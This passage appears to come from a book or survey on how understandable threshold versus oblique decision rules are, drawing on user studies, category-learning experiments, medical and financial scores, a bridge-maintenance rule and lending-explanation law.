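The rotation experiments show which attributes suit a learning program. Researchers have used two methods to study whether a threshold condition also suits people better than a weighted sum. Some give people a printed model and ask them to apply it. Others, mostly psychologists, show people labelled examples and test which boundaries they can learn.

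### Tables, trees and printed rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared four printed formats: decision tables, binary decision trees, if-then rules made of threshold conditions, and oblique rules. Inexperienced users solved problems with these formats, and the study recorded their accuracy, answer time and confidence. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and users preferred them in a vote afterwards. Larger models lowered accuracy and confidence.

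A decision table for the lender would have one column for each combination of income band and debt band, with the decision at the bottom. It would use the same threshold conditions as the lender's tree or rule set, so any advantage over those two formats comes from the layout. The success of tables therefore doesn't show whether threshold or oblique conditions are easier to learn and apply. Only the comparison between the threshold rules and the oblique rules changes the type of condition while keeping the layout roughly the same.

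Even the ranking of layouts varies. *The comprehension of knowledge bases as a factor of effectiveness* compared tables of rules, decision trees, three-dimensional graphs and lists of regression weights in an experiment with DEX, a program for building expert systems. People rated the trees clearly above the program's other displays of its rules, including tables, on seven-point scales for comprehensibility, clarity and difficulty. These ratings measure how easy a format seems, which may differ from how often people get the right answer with it.

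In six studies by Lage and others, with 900 participants in total, people took longer to answer questions about more complex rule sets but did not make significantly more mistakes.

### Working out a model's answer by hand

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested simulatability directly with 1,000 people recruited online. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. For each model, they first worked out its yes-or-no output for a given case, then answered a "what if" question about the output after a small change to one attribute. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who may want to check that a client's risk score is correct and to argue about how a small change in the facts would affect it.

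The table counts correct answers from the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

| Model | Given case | "What if" question | Both correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Slack and colleagues chose the cases so that guessing would be right half the time, so the raw scores overstate how well participants could simulate the models. If everyone who couldn't work out the first answer guessed, about 54 per cent of participants could simulate the tree and 27 per cent the logistic regression. On the "what if" questions about the neural network, participants did not do significantly better than chance.

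These results are relevant to oblique splits because a logistic regression's yes-or-no decision is a single oblique split. Slack and colleagues made up data simple enough for every model to classify all the test cases correctly, so neither model had an advantage in accuracy. They also rotated three of the four data sets, which puts threshold trees at a disadvantage. In one tree they print, which uses only two attributes, one case has to go through ten tests to reach a leaf. The experiment therefore comes close to the comparison that matters most for readable models, between a long threshold model and a short oblique one of equal accuracy. People made fewer mistakes with the threshold model.

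However, the oblique model was much harder to compute than it needed to be. Participants filled in a worksheet with one line per attribute. In Slack and colleagues' example, they had to multiply values like −218 and −220 by weights like 0.2 and −0.09. One of the five weights was zero but still had its own line. After adding the products and a constant, participants had to raise 2.7 to the power of minus the total, add 1, divide 1 by the result, and check whether the answer was above 0.5. The worksheet included a suggestion to type this formula into a search engine.

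The final answer is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so participants could have skipped the formula and looked at the sign of the total. The lender's oblique rule takes only a doubling, a subtraction and a comparison. The gap of 13 percentage points between the tree and the logistic regression therefore probably overstates the difficulty of an oblique rule with two attributes and whole-number weights. The gap also combines all four data sets, so it doesn't show whether the tree's lead was smaller where the boundary was slanted.

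The attribute labels may also have put the trees at a disadvantage. Slack and colleagues labelled the attributes a, b, c and so on to stop people from using what they already knew. With familiar attributes such as blood pressure, a reader may notice if a rule looks wrong, but the experiment excluded this benefit.

### Small changes to a case

A weighted sum should make "what if" questions easier to answer. The applicant with an income of 53,400 and a debt of 21,850 scores 9,700 on the lender's oblique rule and just misses the cut-off of 10,000. If their income rises by 1,000, so does their score, and they pass. The reader needs only one addition, because the effect of a change in one attribute on the score doesn't depend on the others. In a tree, the reader has to check whether the new value crosses any threshold on the applicant's path and, if it does, follow a different branch from there.

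Participants did 15 points better on the "what if" questions with the tree than with the logistic regression, although the logistic regression page showed them their earlier calculations. This is partly because a wrong total in the first calculation carried over into the second. But a gap remained among people who got the first answer right, of whom 83 per cent answered the "what if" question correctly for the tree and 72 per cent for the logistic regression.

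Participants spent much less time on the "what if" questions than on the original cases, for all three models. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that participants reasoned from their first answer instead of running the whole model again. With logistic regression, this requires knowing that changing one attribute changes the total by the size of the change times the attribute's weight. People who work with linear models learn this early, but participants had only a worksheet, and Slack and colleagues suspect that some never understood the task. The gap may be partly due to a lack of training, and a short explanation might have narrowed it.

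### Counting the operations

Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure that could predict how hard any type of model is to simulate, so they counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one case. For each test in a tree, the computer takes three operations to check whether it has reached a leaf, look up an attribute and compare it with the threshold. In the printed tree, a case that goes through five tests takes 17 operations, including two at the leaf, and the case that goes through ten takes 32, so the same tree can take almost twice as much work for one case as for another.

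The complexity score in the rule-ensemble benchmarks measures the size of the whole model. This matters to an auditor who wants to understand every possible decision and so has to read the whole tree. The operation count is more useful to someone who has to explain one decision.

Before collecting the data, Slack and colleagues registered their predictions that more operations would mean more time and more mistakes. Time increased with the number of operations in all the tasks. Some participants needed over 30 minutes to simulate a neural network, and people consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. Mistakes clearly increased only for decision trees. Accuracy showed no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks, perhaps because the number of operations varied too little within each. The ranges of operation counts for these two models also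 did not overlap, so it is hard to separate the effect of the count from the effect of the model type.

The total also counts looking up a value and multiplying −218 by 0.2 as one operation each. That is reasonable for a computer, but most people can look up a value without error, and many can't do the multiplication in their heads. The operation count therefore can't be used to work out how many threshold conditions are as hard for people as one weight in an oblique split, a number the benchmark comparisons also lack. To measure it, an experimenter could print both kinds of condition in the same layout, drop the logistic formula, and add threshold conditions until people made as many mistakes with them as with the weighted sum. The answer would probably depend on the weights, since doubling a debt is much easier than multiplying it by 0.27.

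### Learning a boundary from examples

Psychologists have compared threshold and slanted boundaries in a different task, in which nobody tells the participants the rule. In a typical experiment, participants see a series of circles filled with stripes that vary in width and tilt from circle to circle. They assign each circle to category A or B and then learn whether they were right.

In the *rule-based* version, the boundary is a threshold on one attribute, such as a certain stripe width. For the *information-integration* version, the experimenters rotate both categories by 45 degrees, so the boundary is a slanted line and participants have to use both width and tilt. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, point out that the rotation does not change how spread out each category is or how far apart the two are. A learner who gave the original attributes no special treatment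 would therefore find both versions equally hard. The rotation experiments with learning programs use the same logic.

People usually find the rule-based version easier. The most influential explanation is COVIS ("COmpetition between Verbal and Implicit Systems"), according to which people have two systems for learning categories. With the explicit system, they think up rules they can put into words, hold them in working memory, and test them against feedback. The implicit system gradually associates whole stimuli with responses and depends on the dopamine that the brain releases after positive feedback. On this account, the explicit system can learn a threshold or a conjunction of thresholds, but a slanted boundary is too hard to put into words, so people have to learn it implicitly. Critics think a single learning process can explain the results for both kinds of boundary.

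Experiments with animals suggest that the preference for single attributes does not depend on language. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which eight pigeons learned the rule-based task and eight learned the information-integration task. The two groups learned equally fast and reached the same accuracy. But macaques did much better on the rule-based task. In the first 600 trials of their second task, they got 90 per cent right when it was rule-based and 67 per cent when it was information-integration. Capuchin monkeys gave similar results. In machine-learning terms, the pigeons, unlike the monkeys, behaved like rotationally invariant learners.

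Smith and colleagues conclude that the pigeons could not focus on one attribute while ignoring the other. Humans have the same difficulty with some pairs of attributes, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. With such attributes, the rule-based and information-integration tasks would be equally hard for people to learn too. A threshold on one attribute is therefore easier to learn only if people perceive that attribute as separate from the others.

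The experiments don't test whether readers find printed oblique rules harder to understand, so we can't infer from COVIS that they do. Participants had to discover the boundary over hundreds of trials, whereas someone who reads the lender's oblique rule has it in front of them. The difficulty of putting the boundary into words also depends partly on the attributes. Stripe width and tilt have no common unit, so everyday language has no phrase for a boundary that combines them. But income and debt are both in dollars, so a rule that combines them can be an ordinary sentence, such as "income must be at least 10,000 more than twice the debt." The experiments are more relevant to a loan officer who learns from past decisions without seeing a written policy.

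### One relevant attribute or two

The standard comparison has a weakness even as evidence about learning, because only one attribute matters in the rule-based task, while both matter in the information-integration task. The slanted boundary may be harder to learn simply because participants have to track two attributes. A fairer comparison would use a conjunction, such as "short, upright lines belong in category A, and the rest in category B", which consists of threshold conditions but depends on both attributes. A conjunction also better resembles the rules in a readable tree, which usually contain more than one condition.

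Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues tested this objection in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2025). They started from an experiment in which Smith and others had given some participants feedback after every trial and others only after every six trials. Late feedback made people worse at learning a slanted boundary but not at learning a single threshold. COVIS predicts this because people can hold a rule in working memory until the feedback arrives, while the implicit system's traces of what they saw and did fade too soon. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky then found that late feedback made people worse at learning conjunctions, just as much as slanted boundaries. But they had used lines of varying length and tilt, whereas the original experiment used rectangles of varying size filled with dots of varying density.

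Edmunds and colleagues ran five experiments, with 600 trials per person, to separate the effect of the boundary from the effect of the stimuli. The table shows average accuracy in the last 100 trials for four of them.

| Stimuli | Boundary | Immediate feedback | Late feedback |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Dots | single threshold | 85% | 84% |
| Dots | slanted | 82% | 71% |
| Lines | conjunction | 82% | 74% |
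| Dots, first run | conjunction | 76% | 72% |
| Dots, first run | slanted | 84% | 70% |
| Dots, second run | conjunction | 75% | 72% |
| Dots, second run | slanted | 82% | 70% |

The remaining experiment compared conjunctions and slanted boundaries using line stimuli. Late feedback reduced accuracy from 82 to 71 per cent, with no sign that the type of boundary made a difference. The objection therefore held for lines, because the special effect on slanted boundaries disappeared once both tasks had two relevant attributes. The effect returned in both runs with dots, where late feedback lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the slanted boundary but by only three or four on the conjunction, a drop that was not statistically significant.

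Neither side can easily explain this. COVIS doesn't explain why the stimuli should matter. Its critics might say that the two attributes of the dot stimuli are hard to tell apart, so people use only one even when they should use both. But as Edmunds and colleagues point out, people should then have done the same with the slanted boundary, and it isn't clear why late feedback would hurt them more with that boundary.

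The late feedback was also less informative. Participants heard one high tone for each correct answer in the block of six, then one low tone for each mistake, so they knew how many they had got right but not which ones. That count is enough to judge a simple rule, but someone who learns by associating individual stimuli with responses needs to know which answers were wrong. Late feedback may therefore hurt this kind of learning even if dopamine plays no part.

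The column for immediate feedback is more useful than the dispute over COVIS for choosing between threshold and oblique rules. With dots, participants scored 82 per cent on the slanted boundary and 85 per cent on the single threshold, a difference that was not significant. They did better on the slanted boundary than on the conjunction, by eight percentage points in the first run and seven in the second, each roughly three standard errors. With lines, accuracy was 78 per cent for conjunctions and 77 for slanted boundaries when immediate and late feedback are combined. Threshold conditions are easier to learn in some experiments when one is enough, but these experiments show no such advantage when people have to combine two.

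The participants also seem to have learned the slanted boundary itself rather than approximating it with a threshold on one attribute. A single threshold on size or density would classify at most about 77 per cent correctly in the first dot experiment and 75 per cent in the other two. With immediate feedback, participants averaged 82 to 84 per cent, so at least some of them must have used both attributes. With late feedback they averaged 70 or 71 per cent, which they could have achieved with a single threshold.

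These averages leave out people who scored below 60 per cent in the last 100 trials, whom Edmunds and colleagues treated as non-learners. Most groups lost only a few people, but in the first run with conjunctions and slanted boundaries, 11 of the 20 people learning the slanted boundary from late feedback were excluded, so the table understates how badly that group did. With immediate feedback in the same run, four of 22 people were excluded from the slanted group and one of 21 from the conjunction group, so a little of the slanted boundary's lead may come from dropping more of its weak learners. In the second run, two people were excluded from the conjunction group and none from the slanted group, and the slanted boundary's lead was almost as large.

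Experiments with sounds gave a similar result. Roark and Chandrasekaran (2023), in *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning*, had the same people learn both kinds of category, in sessions at least a week apart. The sounds varied on two attributes, how they changed over time and how they changed across frequencies. The rule-based categories were the four quadrants formed by one threshold on each attribute, so both attributes mattered in both tasks. Among 86 participants, median accuracy was 42 per cent for the rule-based categories and 48 per cent for the information-integration ones. In a second experiment with 93 participants, the medians were 38 and 42 per cent. Guessing would give about 25 per cent, so both tasks were hard, and the rule-based one was no easier.

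Roark and Chandrasekaran also found that people with better working memory did better on both kinds of category. COVIS implies that working memory should help mainly with rule-based categories, since the implicit system hardly uses it. People who learned one kind well also tended to learn the other well, although many changed their strategy between the two.

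## Linear scores and ratios in medicine, finance and engineering

In the experiment with printed models, people worked through a logistic regression with unnamed attributes and weights such as −0.09. Doctors, credit analysts and engineers also use weighted sums and ratios, but these have names and published cut-offs, and the results usually come from a laboratory, chart or computer.

### Body-mass index

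The World Health Organization classes an adult as obese if their body-mass index (BMI), which is w/h² for a weight of w kilograms and a height of h metres, is at least 30. In a table with a BMI column, that rule is a threshold condition on one attribute. In a table with only weight and height, it becomes an oblique split on their logarithms:

ln w − 2 ln h ≥ ln 30 ≈ 3.40.

The weight limit is 91.9 kg for someone 1.75 m tall and 76.8 kg for someone 1.60 m tall, so no single weight threshold is right for both. Between 1.50 m and 1.90 m, the limit rises from 67.5 to 108.3 kg. A threshold model that stays within 2.5 kg of the limit needs nine height bands, each with its own weight threshold.

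In the diabetes example by Behzadimanesh and colleagues, LLTBoost learned ratio conditions that serve as a substitute for BMI. The data came from the 2017–18 round of NHANES, a US national health survey. NHANES publishes a BMI column, so an analyst could have given the threshold rules the same information, but LLTBoost found a useful combination without being given one. This ability matters most when analysts don't know which combination to supply.

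A learned ratio may also differ slightly from the familiar one. If a program chose weights of 1 and −1.7, the rule would limit w/h^1.7. If this rule agreed with the BMI rule at 1.75 m, its limit at 1.60 m would be 78.9 kg instead of 76.8 kg. A doctor would have to decide whether to read the ratio as BMI or as something new. Restricting weights to whole numbers from −5 to 5 would rule out such a ratio but still allow BMI. Behzadimanesh and colleagues note that this restriction works especially well with logarithms, because the weights become simple powers.

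### The anion gap and Altman's Z-score

The *anion gap* is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1 or −1:

anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate,

with all three measured in the blood in millimoles per litre. Positive and negative charges in blood balance, so a large gap usually means that the blood contains negatively charged substances the standard test does not measure, such as lactate or ketones. Normal ranges vary between laboratories, but many treat a gap above 12 as high. When a patient's blood is too acidic, doctors use the gap to narrow down the cause. A high gap suggests ketones, lactate or certain poisons, while a normal one suggests causes such as severe diarrhoea.

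Suppose a patient has a sodium level of 144, a chloride level of 98 and a bicarbonate level of 22. All three are within their typical normal ranges of 135 to 145, 98 to 107 and 22 to 29. But the anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, is 24, twice the usual limit. The three normal ranges form a box, and this patient is inside it, near a corner, so a rule that checks each result separately against its range would miss the high gap.

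In finance, Edward Altman published the *Z-score* in 1968 to predict bankruptcy among manufacturers:

Z = 1.2A + 1.4B + 3.3C + 0.6D + 1.0E.

A is working capital, B retained earnings, C profit before interest and tax, and E sales, each divided by total assets. D is the market value of the company's shares divided by its total liabilities. A score below 1.81 indicates distress, one above 2.99 indicates safety, and scores in between are a grey zone. Altman fitted the weights to data from 66 companies, half of which had gone bankrupt. The score classified 95 per cent of them correctly from accounts about a year before the bankruptcies, though these were the companies used to fit it. Financial data services still publish Z-scores for listed companies.

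The Z-score combines attributes both as ratios and as a weighted sum, since it is an oblique split on five ratios that an expert chose first. Its weights also show how much a change in one ratio offsets a change in another, so one percentage point more profit relative to assets makes up for about 2.4 points less in retained earnings relative to assets. Few readers could calculate the score in their heads, but they rarely need to, because software prints it next to the cut-offs.

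### Points scores and "m of n" conditions

Other professional scores are simple enough to work out by hand. One example in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) is CHADS₂, which estimates the yearly risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A panel of experts chose the items and their points.

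| CHADS₂ score | Yearly risk of stroke |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

Each CHADS₂ point multiplies the risk of stroke by about 1.5. Every item is a threshold or yes/no condition on one attribute, so the score is an axis-aligned additive ensemble. But if the five answers are recorded as yes/no attributes, "the score is at least 2" is an oblique split on them, with weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2.

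The condition "at least 2" takes seven rules when written as a list of conjunctions, one for an earlier stroke and six for the possible pairs of other items. Raising the cut-off to 3 means replacing all seven rules with eight new ones, whereas the user of a points score changes only one number. Ustun and Rudin count this as an advantage of risk scores, because doctors can choose the cut-off after the model is in use.

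The thresholds inside the score still cause jumps. For a patient with no other risk factors, the estimated annual stroke risk rises from 1.9 to 2.8 per cent on their 75th birthday. A later version, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, splits the age increase into two steps, giving one point from age 65 and two from 75.

An *m of n* condition is simpler than a points score because every item counts equally. Doctors diagnose metabolic syndrome when a patient has at least three of five signs: a large waist, high triglycerides, low HDL cholesterol, high blood pressure and high blood sugar. Writing this rule as a list takes ten conjunctions. The symptom rule for major depression in the American diagnostic manual requires five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Writing it as a list would take 105 conjunctions, but clinicians can remember it as one sentence.

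These formats differ in how freely the weights and the cut-off can vary:

| Format | Weights on the yes/no items | Cut-off | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | all 1 | all n items | income and debt limits |
| m of n | all 1 | any number of items | metabolic syndrome |
| Points score | small whole numbers | any whole number | CHADS₂ |
| Free weighted sum | any numbers | any number | logistic regression |

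A model can also restrict the weights on measured attributes to whole numbers. With two attributes, whole-number weights from −5 to 5 allow boundaries in 40 directions, compared with two for threshold conditions. But the restriction makes sense only if the units are comparable. With age in years and income in dollars, a weight of at most 5 means a year of age can offset no more than five dollars. Scores such as CHADS₂ avoid this problem by first turning every attribute into a yes/no item.

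### Learning whole-number scores from data

Ustun and Rudin trace risk scores to a 1928 model of parole violations and list current uses in intensive care, bail and sentencing decisions, and lending. They say scores are popular because people can compute one without a calculator, see how changing several inputs would affect it, and override it for good reason. Wide use is evidence that professionals accept the format, but not that they compute scores correctly or understand them better than a short list of rules.

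Many developers fit a logistic regression and then round its weights, which can discard useful information. For example, weights of 1.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 round to 1, 0, 0 and 0. This removes the last three attributes from the score, although their combined weight of 1.2 was almost as large as the first attribute's.

Ustun and Rudin instead search directly for the best whole-number weights. Their earlier method, SLIM (supersparse linear integer models), looks for a score that makes few mistakes and uses few attributes. According to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), SLIM took them under ten minutes on 1,922 cases. Their later method, RiskSLIM, builds scores that estimate a probability. It minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty for each attribute used, with every weight limited to a small whole number.

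When the search finishes, RiskSLIM can prove that no other score within the limits achieves a better objective value on the training data. If the score still performs badly, the developer knows that the cause is overly tight limits rather than a failed search. The benchmark comparisons between threshold and oblique trees mostly lacked such evidence.

Restricting points to whole numbers can prevent a score from representing weak effects accurately. RiskSLIM normally converts a score to a probability with the logistic function, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An attribute that multiplies the odds by 1.5 must therefore get either zero points, which ignores it, or at least one, which greatly overstates its effect. CHADS₂ can represent weaker effects because it looks up each total in a table of observed risks instead.

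### Which combinations have names

"BMI is at least 30" and "ln w − 2 ln h is at least 3.40" give the same answer for every person. By the complexity measure of Behzadimanesh and colleagues, the first condition scores 3 and the second 4, only because someone has given the ratio a name and a column. Whether a rule counts as axis-aligned therefore depends on which features people have named, as well as on the shape of its boundary.

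Recorded attributes are often combinations too. The lender's "income" is the sum of wages, interest and benefits, and "debt" is the sum of several loans. The condition "income is at least 40,000" therefore tests a single attribute, but it would be an oblique split if the form listed each source of income separately.

Naming a combination of attributes arguably helps only when the combination has a meaning apart from the model. If any name were enough, a program could label its learned combinations z₁, z₂ and so on, then print an axis-aligned tree, and the restriction to threshold conditions would have no effect.

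The anion gap clearly has such a meaning, since it would reflect unmeasured substances in the blood even if nobody used it for diagnosis. BMI is a weaker case because it is a rough proxy for body fat and doesn't distinguish fat from muscle, but researchers can check how well it tracks body fat without using a model of diabetes.

Altman's Z-score is a counterexample. In 1968 it had no meaning apart from the model, because its weights were those that best separated 66 companies. Analysts have since seen the scores of thousands of companies and know roughly what a score of 1.5 implies. The name became useful because the weights stayed the same while analysts learned this. The reply is therefore right about a newly learned combination, but the combination could become meaningful later. That is unlikely if monthly retraining keeps changing the weights.

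People who know a measure by name can also overlook what affects it. Albumin, a blood protein, carries negative charge and accounts for much of the normal anion gap. A patient with low albumin may therefore have a normal gap despite a dangerous amount of lactate, and a doctor who knows only the usual cut-off would miss it. The name doesn't determine the right cut-off either. Japan, for example, defines obesity as a BMI of at least 25.

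### A learned rule for repairing bridges

In bridge maintenance, a learned combination can be compared with ones that engineers already use. A common American rule uses a single threshold, with part of a bridge rehabilitated when its overall condition rating is 4 or lower. National specifications that took effect in 2022 emphasise more detailed data: the share of each type of element in each of four condition states, from best (1) to worst (4). A maintenance rule that uses these data has to combine the four proportions or choose among them.

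Many agencies combine them in a *bridge health index*, a formula that turns the proportions into one number. California flags a bridge for major work when its index falls below 70. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, point out that an oblique split on the proportions closely resembles a threshold on such an index. They trained an oblique tree for steel girders by trial and error in a simulation, with the aim of minimising the long-term cost of maintenance and failures. The tree started with about a thousand decision nodes, but after pruning only one was left. Each year, the rule is to repair the girders if

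5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0,

and otherwise to carry out cheaper routine maintenance. Here s₁ and s₂ are the proportions in states 1 and 2.

In the simulation, this rule cost only about 3 per cent more than a neural network's policy. It cost 25 per cent less than a policy based on the most common condition state, and 10 per cent less than one with thresholds on structural reliability. Those reliability thresholds are equivalent to cut-offs on the estimated probability of failure, which in this simulation is a weighted sum of the four proportions. The learned weights therefore did better than weights with a clear engineering meaning. However, the two policies were optimised using different methods, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

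The rule is short enough to check, and its oblique split is nearly a plain threshold on s₁. The boundary is at s₁ = 67.8 per cent if s₂ is zero, and at 71.2 per cent if every girder outside state 1 is in state 2. "Repair if less than 70 per cent is in state 1" would give the same decision for every bridge outside that range. Moayyedi and Yang did not include this simpler rule in their comparison.

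The weights are also in a strange order. States 3 and 4 have a weight of zero, while state 2, which is better than both, has a negative one. If a bridge has 70 per cent of its girders in state 1 and 30 per cent in state 2, the left-hand side is −0.07 and the rule's output is repair. If the 30 per cent is instead in state 4, the worst state, the left-hand side is 0.12 and the output is only maintenance. A health index would normally rate the first bridge as healthier than the second.

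Moayyedi and Yang show how an agency could add its own condition that calls for rehabilitation when more than 10 per cent is in state 4. The added condition corrects the second bridge's treatment. It also lowered the average simulated cost by about 2 per cent, but a difference that small may be due to chance.

Even a rule with two weights is easy to oversimplify. With 60 per cent in state 1 and 20 per cent in state 2, the formula gives −0.58, so the rule calls for repair, although Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when state 1 is more common than state 2.

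### Reasons for a refusal

A reader may want to know why a model made a particular decision. The lender's applicant with an income of 53,400 and a debt of 21,850 fails under each kind of rule but learns something different from each.

- **Threshold rules.** The applicant owes 6,850 too much for the rule with a debt limit of 15,000, and earns 6,600 too little for the rule with an income minimum of 60,000. Fixing either would be enough.
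- **Oblique rule.** The applicant's score is 9,700, which is 300 short. Another 300 of income would be enough, and so would paying off 150 of debt.
- **Points score.** The applicant has −1 point and needs at least 1. An income of 60,000 would add two points, and a debt of 15,000 or less would add three.

The threshold rules give fixed targets, which are easy to state and remember. With the oblique rule, this applicant can't tell which attribute is at fault but can find a much smaller change that would lead to approval. The points score means little until the lender explains which items would raise it.

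American law requires lenders to give reasons but leaves out most of this detail. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments to that act. Its examples of useful reasons are a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and an "already over-extended financial situation". The last relates what someone owes to what they can afford, so lawmakers had combinations in mind from the start.

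The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the current rules in Regulation B. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender refuses automatically because of one factor, such as a bankruptcy, it must name that factor.

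One reason given in the sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* is that the applicant's income is below the lender's minimum, which is a failed threshold condition. Another, "Excessive obligations in relation to income", describes the lender's oblique rule quite well. A lender that scores income minus twice the debt as a single factor could presumably use that phrase. No such phrase exists for a learned combination of attributes such as length of residence, age of car and number of recent credit inquiries, so the lender would have to divide the score among them.

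The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to do this. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose people who only just passed have an average income of 52,000 and an average debt of 20,000, while the averages for all applicants are 65,000 and 21,000.

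| Comparison group | Applicant's points from income, relative to the group | Applicant's points from debt, relative to the group | Main reason |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Just passed | +1,400 | −3,700 | debt |
| All applicants | −11,600 | −1,700 | income |

The two methods therefore give different main reasons for the same rule and applicant, and the lender may use either. Threshold rules reduce this freedom but don't always remove it. When several boxes lead to approval, as in the lender's rule set, the failed conditions depend on which box the lender compares the applicant with.

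The commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders don't have to disclose thresholds, weights or the size of the shortfall, so an applicant who is $300 short under the oblique rule can receive the same letter as one who is $30,000 short.

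## Pixels, words and neurons: when the raw attributes mean little

A refusal letter can cite income or length of residence because applicants understand those terms. Images, text and the internal values of a neural network often have no attributes that an applicant would understand.

Each handwritten digit in the MNIST collection is a 28-by-28 grid of brightness values. A reader can check the condition "pixel 400 is at least half black" without arithmetic and without considering any other condition. But knowing whether it holds barely helps identify the digit. If the writer starts two pixels further to the right, the digit stays the same, but pixel 400 may turn from black to white. Neighbouring pixels also carry much the same information, so a single one adds little.

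A word is a better attribute than a pixel because anyone can read the condition "the review contains the word 'good'", though "a good film" and "not a good film" both satisfy it. A neuron is usually worse because it is an intermediate number in a network's computation, with no unit or name, and nobody chose it for its meaning.

### Weights as pictures

A weighted sum of hundreds of pixels is unreadable as a formula, but a person can look at it as a picture. In 2023 Good and colleagues applied their method, which regrows a tree while learning the weights of its splits, to MNIST. They show each split's weights at the positions of the pixels, with positive weights in red and negative in blue. Every threshold is zero, so the reader only has to judge whether the pen strokes match the red area or the blue area better. The root split of their smallest tree classifies an image as a one if most of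 its ink is in a short, nearly vertical stroke in the centre.

A penalty that only pushes weights to zero can leave a few scattered pixels. Good and colleagues therefore also penalise differences between neighbouring weights, which produces smooth shapes. These shapes have more non-zero weights but are easier to understand, so the number of non-zero weights is a poor measure of readability here.

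| Splits (digits) | Accuracy | Splits (clothes) | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 92.19% | 8 | 80.24% |
| 36 | 94.19% | 20 | 83.64% |
| 162 | 96.10% | 98 | 85.86% |
| 1,659 | 96.02% | 2,209 | 84.72% |

Good and colleagues compare these trees with ones trained by TAO, the method that refits a tree of fixed shape. The smallest TAO tree scored 89.81 per cent on the digits with 16 splits, so their nine-split tree is both smaller and more accurate. They also compare their 96.10 per cent with TAO's best result, 94.31 per cent, but that comparison is less even. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2021) gives the size of the best TAO tree as 75 nodes, or 37 splits. Good and colleagues' tree scores 94.19 per cent with 36 splits, so the two methods are about equal at that size.

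Pictures of weights work on MNIST because every digit is centred and about the same size. In a photograph, a dog can be anywhere, so no fixed pattern of red and blue will match it. Good and colleagues leave harder images to future work.

### Trees on a network's internal features

Neural networks process photographs by computing new variables in many layers, so one option is to keep those layers and make only the final decision readable. Hada and colleagues split a trained image network into two parts. The first part turns the pixels into the outputs of several thousand neurons, and the second turns those outputs into a class. They replace the second part with a sparse oblique tree, trained with TAO, that uses the neuron outputs as its attributes.

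The test used VGG16, an image network, and photographs from 16 classes such as goldfish, airliner and school bus. The tree receives 8,192 neuron outputs.

| Classifier on the same neurons | Nodes | Neurons used | Test error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The network's own final layers | – | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| Sparse oblique tree | 39 | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| Sparse oblique tree, one leaf per class | 31 | 408 | 9.56% |
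| Threshold tree (CART) | 1,381 | 619 | 21.2% |

The oblique trees have few splits, but each split typically combines many neurons. The tree with one leaf per class uses 408 neurons in 15 splits, an average of at least 27 per split.

A tree that imitates a network might give the same answers for different reasons. Hada and colleagues tested this by using the tree to choose which of the network's neurons to change. Suppose a split sends an image to the right if 2a + b − 3c is at least zero, where a, b and c are neuron outputs, which are never negative. Setting a and b to zero leaves −3c, so every image in which c is above zero goes left. By combining such changes along a path, Hada and colleagues could send every image to a chosen leaf of the tree. They then made the same changes in the original network. For each of the 16 classes, changing about 200 neurons was enough to make the network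 assign almost all images to that class. When they instead kept only the 1,366 neurons that the tree uses and set the rest to zero, the network classified about as well as before. The tree therefore uses neurons that the network depends on.

They also used a random rotation to mix all the neuron outputs together. This made no difference to an oblique tree without a sparsity penalty, but with the penalty, the test error rose to 11.3 per cent, much higher than on the original neurons. Like the recorded attributes in most tables, the individual neurons are therefore better attributes than random mixtures of them, although nobody designed the neurons to be.

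The sparse tree also gives some idea of what the network has learned. It groups the classes largely by their surroundings, with speedboats, killer whales and bald eagles in one branch and fire engines and sports cars in another. Goldfish are far from the sea animals because the training photographs show them in bowls. The grouping suggests that the network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road. But Hada and colleagues inferred the role of surroundings from the classes at the leaves, not from the neurons, and they call the meaning of the neuron groups an open problem.

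### Spreading sparsity over the tree

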